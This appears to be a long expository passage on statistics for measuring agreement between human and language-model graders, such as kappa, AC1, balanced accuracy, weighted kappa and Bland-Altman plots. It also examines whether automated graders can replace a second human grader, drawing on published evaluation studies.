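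These figures also show that a high alpha, like a low one, can rest on very little evidence when a category is this rare. There were about 300 responses, each in six languages. A model that labeled only one of these 1,800 versions a refusal would get an alpha of 0.00. The 0.86 fits a model that did this and also labeled one other response a refusal in all six languages. If so, that one response accounts for the whole difference between no reliability and high reliability.

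The clinical example that Zec and colleagues use to recommend AC1 can also be read as evidence against their recommendation. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The totals imply that nine trials received a "community" label from at least one evaluator, but only one received it from two evaluators and none from all three. The evaluators could hardly have agreed less on which trials belonged in the rare category. On another question, about the trials' design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The researchers themselves say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, so the low kappa was a fair warning.

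Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, chose AC1 as their main statistic for comparing people's and language models' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. Only 27% of the judgments in one collection and 15% in the other were "relevant", and the researchers split the data into clusters that could be even more lopsided. They found that kappa fell towards zero in lopsided clusters while AC1 continued to vary. But AC1 can be high even when a model misses every relevant document. If people mark 5 documents in a cluster of 100 as relevant and a model marks none, AC1 is 0.95. Since the researchers wanted to find where models overlook relevant material, they would have done well to report agreement on the relevant documents too.

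### Balanced accuracy and trusted labels

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement statistics are the wrong tool for choosing an automated grader, and that evaluators should measure its errors on passes and fails separately. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true fails that it fails, and its specificity is the share of true passes that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, however rare fails are.

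Their argument starts from a common use of automated graders, which is to compare how often different AI models fail. If a model's true fail rate is *x*, the grader will report a rate of

sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

The gap a grader measures between two models' fail rates equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. With a J of 0.61, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as about 6. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J.

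The paper compares two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a policy. Grader A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Grader B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Grader B was right on about 90% of responses, compared with 85% for Grader A, and had a slightly higher kappa (0.42 vs. 0.38). But Grader A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 vs. 0.75) and would shrink the differences between models less.

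In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the grader that ranked models best, while ordinary accuracy did so in 68%. The simulation drew the graders' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of its graders were worse than any an evaluator would seriously consider, and the advantage may differ in practice. A school might prefer Grader B because it would wrongly fail about half as many good answers, and Collot and colleagues accept that some uses call for other measures.

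The larger obstacle is that sensitivity and specificity require a gold standard, which essays and proofs lack. Collot and colleagues assume that the evaluator has one, and reject kappa partly because correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known. An evaluator without a gold standard might be tempted to use the first grader's marks as one.

Suppose again that both graders are right on 95% of essays in each class, so that each has a true balanced accuracy of 0.95. Measured against the first grader, the second grader scores 0.90 in the balanced class. In the skewed class, the second grader fails 2 of the 7 essays the first grader failed and passes 88 of the 93 the first grader passed, which gives a score of (0.286 + 0.946) ÷ 2 = 0.62. This score is low because only about two essays deserved to fail. Most of the first grader's seven fails were therefore mistakes, and the second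 grader lost credit for correctly passing those essays.

Balanced accuracy is therefore independent of prevalence only when the labels are right. When it is computed against another person's marks, it still has the dependence on prevalence that it was meant to remove. Youden's J in the skewed class is 0.23, the same as kappa, and the two are always equal when both graders have the same pass rate.

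### The Landis and Koch labels

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It runs from "slight" (0 to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) to "almost perfect" (0.81 to 1). Landis and Koch based the cut-offs on their own opinion and gave no evidence for them.

The labels do not carry over from one statistic to another. In the skewed class, agreement between the graders is "fair" by kappa, "substantial" by prevalence-adjusted kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1 for this reason. A researcher who switches from kappa to AC1 and keeps the labels can make a weak result look excellent using the same marks.

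The labels also depend on the sample. The same two graders earn "substantial" in the balanced class and "fair" in the skewed one. The labels can mislead even in a balanced class, where two graders who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would have a kappa of only 0.49, or "moderate". Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies are only broadly comparable. A program's kappa of 0.7 in one study therefore doesn't prove that it grades better than people who had a kappa of 0.5 in another.

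### What to report

Evaluators help readers most by publishing the four counts for each binary rubric item, for the two people and for the program paired with each person, all on the same answers. Readers can calculate every agreement statistic in this section from these counts. They can also see how many fails there were, and so whether a 98% agreement rate, for example, came from a set of answers with only one violation.

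The text should report raw agreement alongside agreement on passes, agreement on fails and each grader's pass rate. Kappa or pi is worth adding, with a confidence interval and a statement of which one was used. AC1 can accompany kappa or pi but should not replace it. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more statistics, which should support the same conclusion. If kappa is low and AC1 is high, the reader should check the agreement on fails before trusting either.

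Combining the marks from several rubric items in one table can inflate kappa. Suppose 95% of essays pass "takes a clear position" and only 5% pass "answers an objection". Two graders who mark at random at those rates, without reading the essays, will agree on 90.5% of the marks for each item, and kappa for each item is 0. In the combined table, half of all the marks are passes, so expected agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.81. This high kappa comes entirely from the difference in pass rates between the two items.

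Calculating kappa for each item avoids this, but if both graders pass every essay on an item, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. To get around this, Moons and Vandervieren describe averaging the observed and expected agreement over the items first, then applying the formula once. They cite a simulation in which this pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than an average of separate kappas. In the example above, pooled kappa is correctly 0.

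If fails are scarce, the evaluator can over-sample answers that seem likely to fail and reweight the raw agreement rate as usual. Kappa will usually be higher on this sample than on ordinary answers, so the report should give the sample's share of fails. If the sample still has only two or three fails, it is better to say that the study could not test whether the program recognises them.

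## Agreement on partial-credit items

The scores on a partial-credit item are ordered, so two graders can disagree by a little or by a lot, but Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement the same. Suppose a person gives four essays 0, 1, 2 and 3 points for their use of evidence. One program gives the same essays 1, 0, 3 and 2, so it is always one point off. Another gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0, which reverses the person's ranking. Kappa is −0.33 for both programs, because neither ever matches the person and both use each score once.

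### Weighted kappa

Cohen dealt with this in 1968 by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is the number of levels between the two marks with linear weights, and the square of that number with quadratic weights, so under quadratic weights a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The penalty expected by chance is the average penalty over every possible pairing of one grader's marks with the other's. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.60 for the program that is always one point off and −1 for the program that reverses the order. A binary item has only one possible size of disagreement, so weighted kappa equals plain kappa.

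Quadratic weights usually produce higher kappa values than linear ones. *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy*, a study of software that rates images from a swallowed camera, used linear weights because the higher values tend to make differences between raters look smaller. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both. Both kinds of weights treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which a rubric's wording may not justify.

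### One set of marks, eleven statistics

Suppose a human gives four essays 0, 1, 2 and 3 on an item marked out of 4, and a machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Statistic | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line |
| Exact agreement | 0% | how often the marks match |
| Agreement within one level | 100% | how often the marks are at most one level apart |
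| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | matches beyond chance |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 | closeness beyond chance, with penalties in proportion to the gap |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | closeness beyond chance, with large gaps counting most |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.73 | closeness in rank beyond chance, for any number of graders |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | agreement after removing constant differences in severity |
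| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | agreement with differences in severity counted as error |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point | the average size of the gap |
| Mean difference | +1 point | the machine's leniency compared with the human |

The human's and the machine's marks always differ by 1, so their average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the human's marks with each of the machine's gives 16 pairs with an average squared difference of 3.5. The quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71.

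Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but pools all the graders' marks to calculate the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing marks. The ordinal version doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced. It measures the distance between two levels by adding half the number of marks given at those two levels to the number given at any levels in between. In the example, the graders gave one 0, two 1s and two 2s in total, so the distance from 0 to 1 is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the distance from 1 to 2 is 1 + 1 = 2. Alpha uses the squares of these distances as penalties.

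The intraclass correlation estimates reliability. Its consistency form ignores any constant gap between graders, so it suits a competition in which only the order matters. The absolute-agreement form is right when the mark itself has consequences, such as a pass. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* notes that quadratic weighted kappa is equivalent to an intraclass correlation. The equivalent form is absolute agreement, and the two values are close only in larger samples. Repeating the four pairs of marks above a hundred times would lower the intraclass correlation from 0.77 to 0.71.

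### Correlation and leniency

A correlation of 1 between two graders means only that their marks, plotted against each other, lie on an upward-sloping straight line. A machine that added a point to every human mark, or halved every one, would still have a correlation of 1 with the human. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, warned doctors about this problem using two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The meters' readings for 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, but they could plausibly differ by nearly 80 litres a minute in either direction, which was far too much for clinical use.

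Correlation also depends on how varied the sample is. The correlation between the meters' readings was 0.88 among people who scored below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above, compared with 0.94 for everyone together. The meters cannot have agreed less well in both halves of the group than in the whole, so the lower correlations reflect the narrower range of readings in each half. The same caution applies to weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, which also compare disagreement with the spread of the marks.

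Bland and Altman proposed plotting the difference between two measurements against their average. In grading, each point is one answer, and the mean difference (machine minus human) measures the machine's leniency. Lines drawn two standard deviations above and below the mean, called the limits of agreement, should contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normally distributed. In the example, all four points lie at +1 and the standard deviation is zero, so leniency accounts for all of the disagreement. If the points sloped, the machine's leniency would depend on how good the answer is.

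The plot works best for total marks. On an item with four or five levels, dozens of answers land on the same few points, so a table of how often the difference was −1, 0 or +1 is easier to read.

### Item marks and total marks

Errors on separate rubric items can cancel out in the total. Two people, for example, gave the Market Street essay the same total despite disagreeing on most of the rubric. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, using four ways of prompting. When GPT-4o had only the essay and the rubric, its average overall mark was 1.2 points out of 100 above the human one, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but its average mark for presentation was 8 points below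 the human one.

The gaps on single essays were much larger. Across the models and prompts, overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above, and marks for organisation from 37 below to 40 above. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of this disagreement is that person's error. Still, a student who relied on the program's marks to decide what to improve could easily work on the wrong thing.

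Leniency adds up across items, while independent random errors partly cancel. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, and on each one a program is 0.2 points too lenient on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. If both graders' marks have a standard deviation of 1, the leniency lowers quadratic weighted kappa on a single item only from 0.88 to 0.86. In the total score, it adds up to 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, while the random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5 × √20 = 2.2 points if they are independent. If they are positively correlated, for example because a fluent style raises a program's marks on every item, they add up faster.

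### Marks pulled towards the middle

A program can also mark weak answers too high and strong ones too low. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the 2026 report of a Cambridge-led project, compared three language models' marks with the official marks for 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three universities. The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

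| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The models' marks were equally far from the human marks at Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was much higher at Cambridge. One likely reason is that the Cambridge marks were more spread out, so a five-point gap was smaller relative to the spread. The researchers used 153 of the essays to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then included those essays in the results, so the figures may slightly overstate agreement.

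The models agreed with one another better than with people. Their intraclass correlation was 0.91, although all three chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays. OpRaise doesn't specify whether this correlation is for a single model or for the average of the three. The correlation for an average is always higher, and a value of 0.77 for a single model would correspond to 0.91 for the average of three. The reported 0.91 is probably for the average, since the lowest quadratic weighted kappa between two models was just above 0.74.

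On average, every model marked essays several points lower than humans did when the human mark was 75, and several points higher when it was 50. Some prompts described the expected distribution of marks and told the model to correct for this tendency, but the tendency persisted even with the best prompts.

However, OpRaise plotted the gap between the two marks against the human mark, and *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) showed that such a plot slopes downwards even when neither method is biased. This is because the essays with the highest human marks include many that the human overrated, and any other grader will tend to mark those lower. If two graders' marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the gap (the second grader's mark minus the first's) and the first grader's mark is −√((1 − *r*) ÷ 2). For an *r* of 0.5, close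 to the Nottingham figure, this is −0.5.

Regression to the mean can account for gaps of several points. Suppose a human and a program both average 60, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. Essays that the human marked at 75 will then average 67.5 from the program, so the program seems to pull marks towards the middle. But essays that the program marked at 75 will also average 67.5 from the human, so the human seems to do the same. A second human grader compared with the first could show the same gap.

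The spread of the marks is better evidence. OpRaise calculated a compression score, which is 1 if the program's marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. Even a perfect program would score below 1, because errors in the human marks widen their spread. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, a program that gave every essay its true score would have a spread √0.6 ≈ 0.77 times as wide. A score of 0.82 may therefore be due entirely to errors in the human marks, but a score of 0.47 could be explained this way only if their reliability were about 0.22. That is implausibly low for official marks that the universities had moderated, so at least some of the compression is real.

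Kay and colleagues also found a narrower spread in the program's scores for every criterion and every prompt. They estimated that an essay the human scored one point higher got only 0.04 points more from the program. The narrower spread alone can't explain such a weak relationship, because a program that ranked the essays exactly as the human did but used half the spread would give 0.5 points more. The main cause must be disagreement about which essays were better. The researchers had also picked essays to cover a wide range of human marks, which brings in more essays that the human had overrated or underrated.

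### Three levels or two

Evaluators sometimes drop partial credit because graders agree more without it. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine experts and three language models judge 303 reports by AI research systems. Each rubric item had three levels: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, which applies the formula for agreement on fails to each level and averages the results. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57, and it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They concluded that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

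Part of the rise is automatic, because merging two levels can remove disagreements but never create them. A program that assigned the levels at random, using each as often as the experts did, would have a macro F1 of 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, a gain of 17 points.

An invented set of 90 marks shows why the rest of the rise doesn't settle the matter either.

| | Program: not satisfied | Program: partially | Program: satisfied |
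|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: not satisfied | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Expert: partially | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert: satisfied | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging the two lower levels raises macro F1 for these marks from 0.56 to 0.75, much like the published scores, but lowers quadratic weighted kappa from 0.67 to 0.50. Merging hides the 20 disagreements between the lower levels, but it also discards useful information that the middle level carried in this case. The other 20 disagreements were only one level apart, and after merging they count as the largest disagreement possible.

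If those other 20 disagreements had been between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", both F1 scores would be the same, but merging would raise quadratic weighted kappa from 0.27 to 0.50. The published F1 scores therefore fit either conclusion, and only the full table of counts could show which is correct.

The three research systems finished in the same order with two levels as with three, so partial credit was not needed to rank them. However, adding short examples to the rubric items raised macro F1 by about three points with three levels and two points with two. Unclear wording may therefore cause some of the disagreement, and an evaluator can fix wording without removing the partial-credit level.

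### Rare levels and "not applicable"

Levels that graders rarely use cause the same trouble as rare fails on binary items, and weighted kappa has the same paradox as plain kappa. Overall agreement can also hide a grader's failure on a rare level. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a language model on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations whose reference labels also came from a language model. The model matched 81% of the labels for response length but recognised only 14% of the verbose responses. Calculating agreement separately for each level, as for passes and fails, would show such a gap.

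On the four items with ordered levels, the model matched the reference label 38–58% of the time and came within one level 85–93% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to achieve on a short scale. On a three-level item, for example, a program that always gives the middle mark is never more than one level off.

If a level is very rare, an evaluator may want to merge it with an adjacent one. The evaluator should decide this before comparing the graders, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever merge makes the program look better.

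"Not applicable" falls outside the ordered levels. A grader might use it, for example, when a rubric awards points for handling conflicting sources but an essay's sources don't conflict. Scoring it as 0 turns a disagreement about whether the item applies into one about quality, and also changes the total. A pupil with 6 out of 8 on the other items has 75% if the grader skips a two-point item, but 60% if the grader scores it as 0. Autorubric lets users choose between these and other treatments, so two evaluators could get different totals from identical judgements.

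Leaving these marks out of the agreement statistics, however, hides disagreements about whether an item applies. Suppose a human and a program each mark an item "not applicable" for 20 essays out of 100, but only 5 essays get that mark from both. Weighted kappa can use only the 65 essays that both graders scored, and a program could raise its kappa by marking hard essays "not applicable". Rao and Callison-Burch count "not applicable" as a label when they calculate exact agreement but exclude it from kappa, so their two statistics can cover different sets of answers. It is clearer to treat "does this item apply?" as a binary item with its own four counts, and to report weighted kappa for the answers that both graders scored, along with the number of those answers.

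### Separating strictness from other disagreement

Subtracting the mean difference is a simple way to remove a program's leniency, but it works badly near the ends of a scale. A lenient program can't give more than full marks, so its leniency seems to disappear on the best answers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a regression model that avoids this problem.

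The model assumes that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale and that cutpoints divide the scale into the marks a grader can give. An answer's position depends on several effects added together:

position = overall average + grader's leniency + effect of the answer's author + easiness of the question + grader's leniency on that question

The probability of a mark at or below level *j* then follows from

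log-odds(mark ≤ *j*) = cutpoint *j* − position

Suppose an item has marks from 0 to 3, with cutpoints at −2, 0 and 2. An answer at position 1 has a 27% chance of getting full marks. For a grader who is 1 unit stricter, the same answer is at position 0 and has a 12% chance. The model is fitted to all the marks at once, so its estimate of each grader's strictness allows for which questions and authors they happened to grade. It also estimates the cutpoints, which show whether the levels are evenly spaced, as weighted kappa assumes. The researchers use Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each effect.

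Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the model on simulated marks for four questions, with human graders who are consistently more generous than the automated ones. Krippendorff's alpha for these marks is below zero. Alpha can be negative even when graders rank the answers identically. For example, if a human gives two essays 2 and 3 and a machine gives them 0 and 1, alpha is −0.2. When Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's estimated leniency and simulate the marks again, alpha rises substantially. Most of the disagreement was therefore about severity, which an evaluator might correct by adjusting the program's instructions or its marks. If alpha had stayed low, the graders would have disagreed about which answers were better, and adjusting for severity would not help.

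Because the data are simulated, the demonstration shows that the method can detect a difference in severity, but not how much of the disagreement between real graders comes from such differences. The model also shifts all of a grader's marks in the same direction, so it can miss a program that pulls marks towards the middle but is neither strict nor lenient on average. To account for this, the evaluator would need to add a term that lets each grader's scale stretch or shrink. The adjusted alpha describes agreement after a correction for severity, so the unadjusted alpha is the one that applies to the program's users until the evaluator actually corrects the program.

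### What to report for partial-credit items

As with binary items, the most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts for each pair of graders, with one grader's levels as rows and the other's as columns. For an item with four levels, each table has only 16 counts.

The mean difference and the mean absolute error belong together in the text, because both are in points and anyone who uses the rubric can judge whether they matter. A mean difference of zero with a large absolute error suggests erratic marking, or generosity on some answers that offsets harshness on others. Exact agreement is also easy to understand, as is agreement within one level on scales with enough levels to make it informative.

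Quadratic weighted kappa is worth including because so many studies use it. Linear weighted kappa should accompany it, with a confidence interval for each. Both depend on how varied the answers are, so readers also need the standard deviation of each grader's marks, which also helps show whether either grader uses a narrow range of marks. Ordinal alpha is more suitable when there are more than two graders or some marks are missing. An intraclass correlation should be reported with whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it applies to one grader or to the average of several. Correlation can be added to show how similarly the graders rank the answers, but it should never be the only statistic.

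The report should give a separate mean difference and limits of agreement for total marks, and plot the differences against the averages. If the total decides a grade, the report should also give the share of answers that would receive different grades from the program and the human, since a two-point gap changes the grade only near a grade boundary.

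## The second human as the yardstick for the machine

In *BLUEX v2*, two human reviewers each made 200 binary judgements about the same answers to Brazilian exam questions. They agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The automated grader, a language model called Sabiá-4, agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. *BLUEX v2* called the kappa between the two humans the practical ceiling and concluded that Sabiá-4 was reliable enough to grade the benchmark without human help.

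Evaluators who reason this way rely on an argument they seldom write out:

1. The second grader is an acceptable grader.
2. The evaluator compares the second grader and the program with the first grader on the same items, using the same reference marks and the same statistic.
3. The program agrees with the first grader at least as well as the second grader does.
4. The program is therefore an acceptable substitute for the second grader.

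Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require an answer key. It also holds a program only to a standard that people can meet, which seems fair on tasks where careful people disagree. A school that would happily let a colleague mark the Market Street essays needs some reason to refuse a program that marks them just as a colleague would. But each premise can be false while the others are true, and recent studies provide examples.

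### When the program agrees less often than the second human

In *BLUEX v2*, the program agreed with each of the two reviewers less often than they agreed with each other, by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 judgements, while the program disagreed with one of them on 21 and with the other on 26, roughly twice as many.

These counts also show how often the program contradicted both reviewers at once. Each time it did, it added one disagreement to each of its two totals. Each time the reviewers split, the program matched one and not the other, which added one disagreement to one total. The 11 split judgements therefore account for 11 of the program's 21 + 26 = 47 disagreements, and the other 36 come from 18 judgements on which it contradicted both reviewers. So most of its disagreements were not about borderline cases that also divide people. The program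 gave the opposite mark on nearly one in ten of the 189 judgements on which the reviewers agreed.

It is less clear whether the program was more lenient or stricter than the reviewers. The researchers found that it tended to mark a criterion as met when the humans did not, and they considered slight leniency the safer error in a benchmark that ranks models. However, the published kappas imply that the program gave the rarer of the two marks about 52 times, compared with about 33 and 42 times for the reviewers. If the program was lenient, the rarer mark must have been "met", which means the reviewers found only about a fifth of the criteria met. That would be odd in a benchmark where the average score was about 8 out of 10. Either the sample was unusually hard or the program was stricter than the reviewers. The four counts of agreement and disagreement for each pair of graders would show which.

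The test also somewhat favoured the program, because the researchers had refined its instructions by studying where it disagreed with human annotations. If any of those annotations were among the 200 judgements, the program probably falls further short on new answers.

The program can still be useful, but the substitution argument can't justify using it, so the case has to rest on what the marks are for. The benchmark ranks 21 models by their average score on 880 questions, and random errors largely cancel out over that many answers. A candidate whose university place depends on a few answers can't rely on errors cancelling out.

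OpenAI drew a more cautious conclusion from a gap of about the same size. In *GDPval* (2025), its test of AI on professional work, industry experts chose the better of two finished work products. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader agreed with an expert on 66%. OpenAI warned that the grader was "not a full substitute" for the experts, a warning repeated in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If ties are set aside, a coin toss would match an expert's choice half the time, so the experts beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16, about a quarter less.

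GDPval's figures are for preferences between two outputs, so they aren't directly comparable with agreement on rubric items. A grader who is equally generous to every output will still pick the same winners, so high agreement on preferences wouldn't show that the grader could decide whether a single piece of work deserved to pass.

### When the program agrees more often

When Hajizada and colleagues tested their program for grading data-analysis notebooks, it agreed with each of two instructors more closely than the instructors agreed with each other. The program had kappas of 0.87 and 0.84 with the instructors, who had a kappa of 0.77 with each other. The instructors' scores for a question differed by 0.24 points on average, and the program's differed from each instructor's by 0.15.

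The average gaps show roughly where the program's scores lay. If a score lies between two others, its distances from them add up to the gap between them. If it lies outside, the sum is larger by twice its distance from the nearer score. Here the sum is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which is 0.06 more than the instructors' gap of 0.24, so the program's scores were on average only 0.03 points outside the instructors' range. A grader who stays between two people will usually be closer to each of them than they are to each other, but isn't necessarily a better judge than either.

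The evidence is also thin. The 130 scores came from only five students answering 26 questions, and the questions build on one another, so one dispute about a student's early choice could affect several scores. The kappas also come from a single run of GPT-4.1 mini. When the researchers later ran it five times on 23 students' notebooks, fewer than half of the students received the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 3 points. The researchers now recommend the larger GPT-4.1 instead.

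Hajizada and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's totals with the marks teaching staff had given 171 older lab tests. The average gap ranged from about 4% of the available marks on one test to about 20% on another. No second person had marked these tests, so nobody can say whether a 20% gap would be unusual between two human graders. Five students' work can't support a much stronger conclusion than the one they draw, which is that the program can provide a first pass for an instructor to review and that their comparison "does not establish superiority".

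### Comparing like with like

A program can appear to match or beat a human grader because the two graded different items. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether language models abandon a reasonable position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o marked each response 0 if the model held its position, 1 if it partly gave way and 2 if it gave way completely. One person marked 152 of the responses to check GPT-4o's marks, and a second person marked 30 of those 152.

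GPT-4o agreed with each of the two people slightly more than they agreed with each other about whether a model had given way at all. On the 30 responses that all three marked, its kappas with the two people were between 0.405 and 0.469, while the two people agreed with each other on 70%, with a kappa of 0.395. Across all 152 responses, GPT-4o agreed with the first person on 77.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. Much of this larger lead over the human kappa came from the other 122 responses, on which GPT-4o agreed more closely with the first person.

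Even the fair comparison is fragile, since the two people's kappa would have been about 0.46 if they had agreed on one more response. On the full three-level scale, Au and Noronha report exact agreement of 61.8% for the program on the 152 responses and 66.7% for the humans on the 30. The program looks worse here, but the two figures cover different sets of responses, so this comparison is as unreliable as the one that favoured the program.

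Human-human and human-machine agreement can also be measured with different statistics and against different reference marks. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026), three instructors and four language models marked 1,200 short answers from an exam on Linux commands. The instructors had an intraclass correlation of 0.949 with one another, and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with the full rubric, reached 0.888. But the instructors' figure measures absolute agreement between individuals, while the model's measures consistency with the instructors' consensus mark.

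Both differences favour the model. Measuring consistency helps it only slightly, because Gemini was barely stricter than the instructors overall. A consensus of three people also contains less random error than one person's marks, so it is easier to agree with. If the consensus is an average, the marks of a fourth instructor as reliable as the other three would correlate with it at about 0.965. The fair yardstick for the model is therefore closer to 0.965 than to 0.949.

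Two instructors' marks for an answer differed by an average of 0.028 points, while Gemini's differed from the consensus by an average of 0.100, on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. The instructors' rubric listed accepted solutions and the deduction for each common mistake, which left them little to disagree about. With such a rubric, a program can be quite accurate and still differ from the consensus more than three times as much as two instructors differ from each other.

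Gemini may have fallen short partly because it saw less than the instructors did. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues noticed that the models often penalised students for using a file name that differed from the model answer's, even when the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. The models marked each answer in isolation, while the instructors could follow what the student was doing. For a fair comparison, both graders need the same context as well as the same items.

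A program may instead have help that the second human lacks. In Globerson and colleagues' study of conversation skills, a language model rated each turn of a conversation, and a regression converted the ratings into an overall score. To test the program on each conversation, the researchers fitted the regression to the experts' scores for all the others. The program could therefore learn how severe these experts were. The experts had also adjusted to each other during training, so the program's advantage may have been small. But a third expert who joined later would not have had the same chance to learn how severely the others scored.

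### Who counts as an acceptable second grader

Au and Noronha attribute most of the disagreement behind their study's kappa of 0.395 to responses near the boundary between holding a position and giving way, rather than to a systematic fault in GPT-4o. This is plausible, since GPT-4o and the first human grader gave marks two levels apart on only 4 of the 152 responses. But if people can't agree where the boundary lies, a program that matches them can't reliably measure how often models cross it.

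Suppose the two human graders are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and are equally likely to err in either direction. If they agree on 70% of responses, each is right about 82% of the time. An equally accurate program would report that a model had given way in about 18% of conversations even if it never had. In Au and Noronha's single-turn test, where the user challenges the model only once, the lowest overall rate for any model was 23%, so grading errors could account for most of it. Even if the program were about as good as a person at this task, neither would be accurate enough to make such low rates trustworthy.

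Parity can occur at even lower levels of agreement. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Scarlatos and colleagues had two people evaluate 50 examples of AI tutoring. The two people's rubric scores correlated at only 0.15, while the average correlation between a person and GPT-4o was 0.27. Premise 3 is true by a wide margin, but the argument fails because the two people's scores were too weakly related for either person to be a usable yardstick.

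A second grader can also be unsuitable because they lack the expertise the task requires. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two groups of non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked school pupils' argumentative essays after a training module. Three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology at college, marked answers to specialised biology questions but received no training. The researchers measured the error of both GPT-4.1 and the non-experts against the combined marks of experts.

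Unlike most of the other studies, this one compared the human graders and GPT-4.1 on the same items, against the same reference and with the same statistic. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the researchers found that GPT-4.1's average error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, it was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant.

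The biology result depends heavily on which human is the yardstick. The three research assistants had an average error of 18.7%, and without the adjustment GPT-4.1's error was significantly lower, by 5.3 points. The adjusted comparison uses a human error of 13.7%, so it probably compares GPT-4.1 with one of the more accurate assistants rather than with all three. With only three assistants, either figure could have been quite different if someone else had taken part.

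The report recommends using automated graders to "replace or augment" non-expert graders, and its results give this some support. The program also cost less than a thousandth as much. But matching people who know little biology doesn't show that the program could replace a biologist. RAND had separate marks from three doctoral-level biologists for each biology answer. It could have tested whether the program can do an expert's job by scoring each biologist against the other two, and the program against the same pairs.

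OpenAI made this kind of comparison for *HealthBench* (2025), its test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether the models' responses met specific criteria, and OpenAI measured how closely GPT-4.1 and individual physicians matched other physicians' judgements. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of the seven themes, such as emergency referrals. It ranked in the upper half of physicians on six themes and above the bottom third on all seven.

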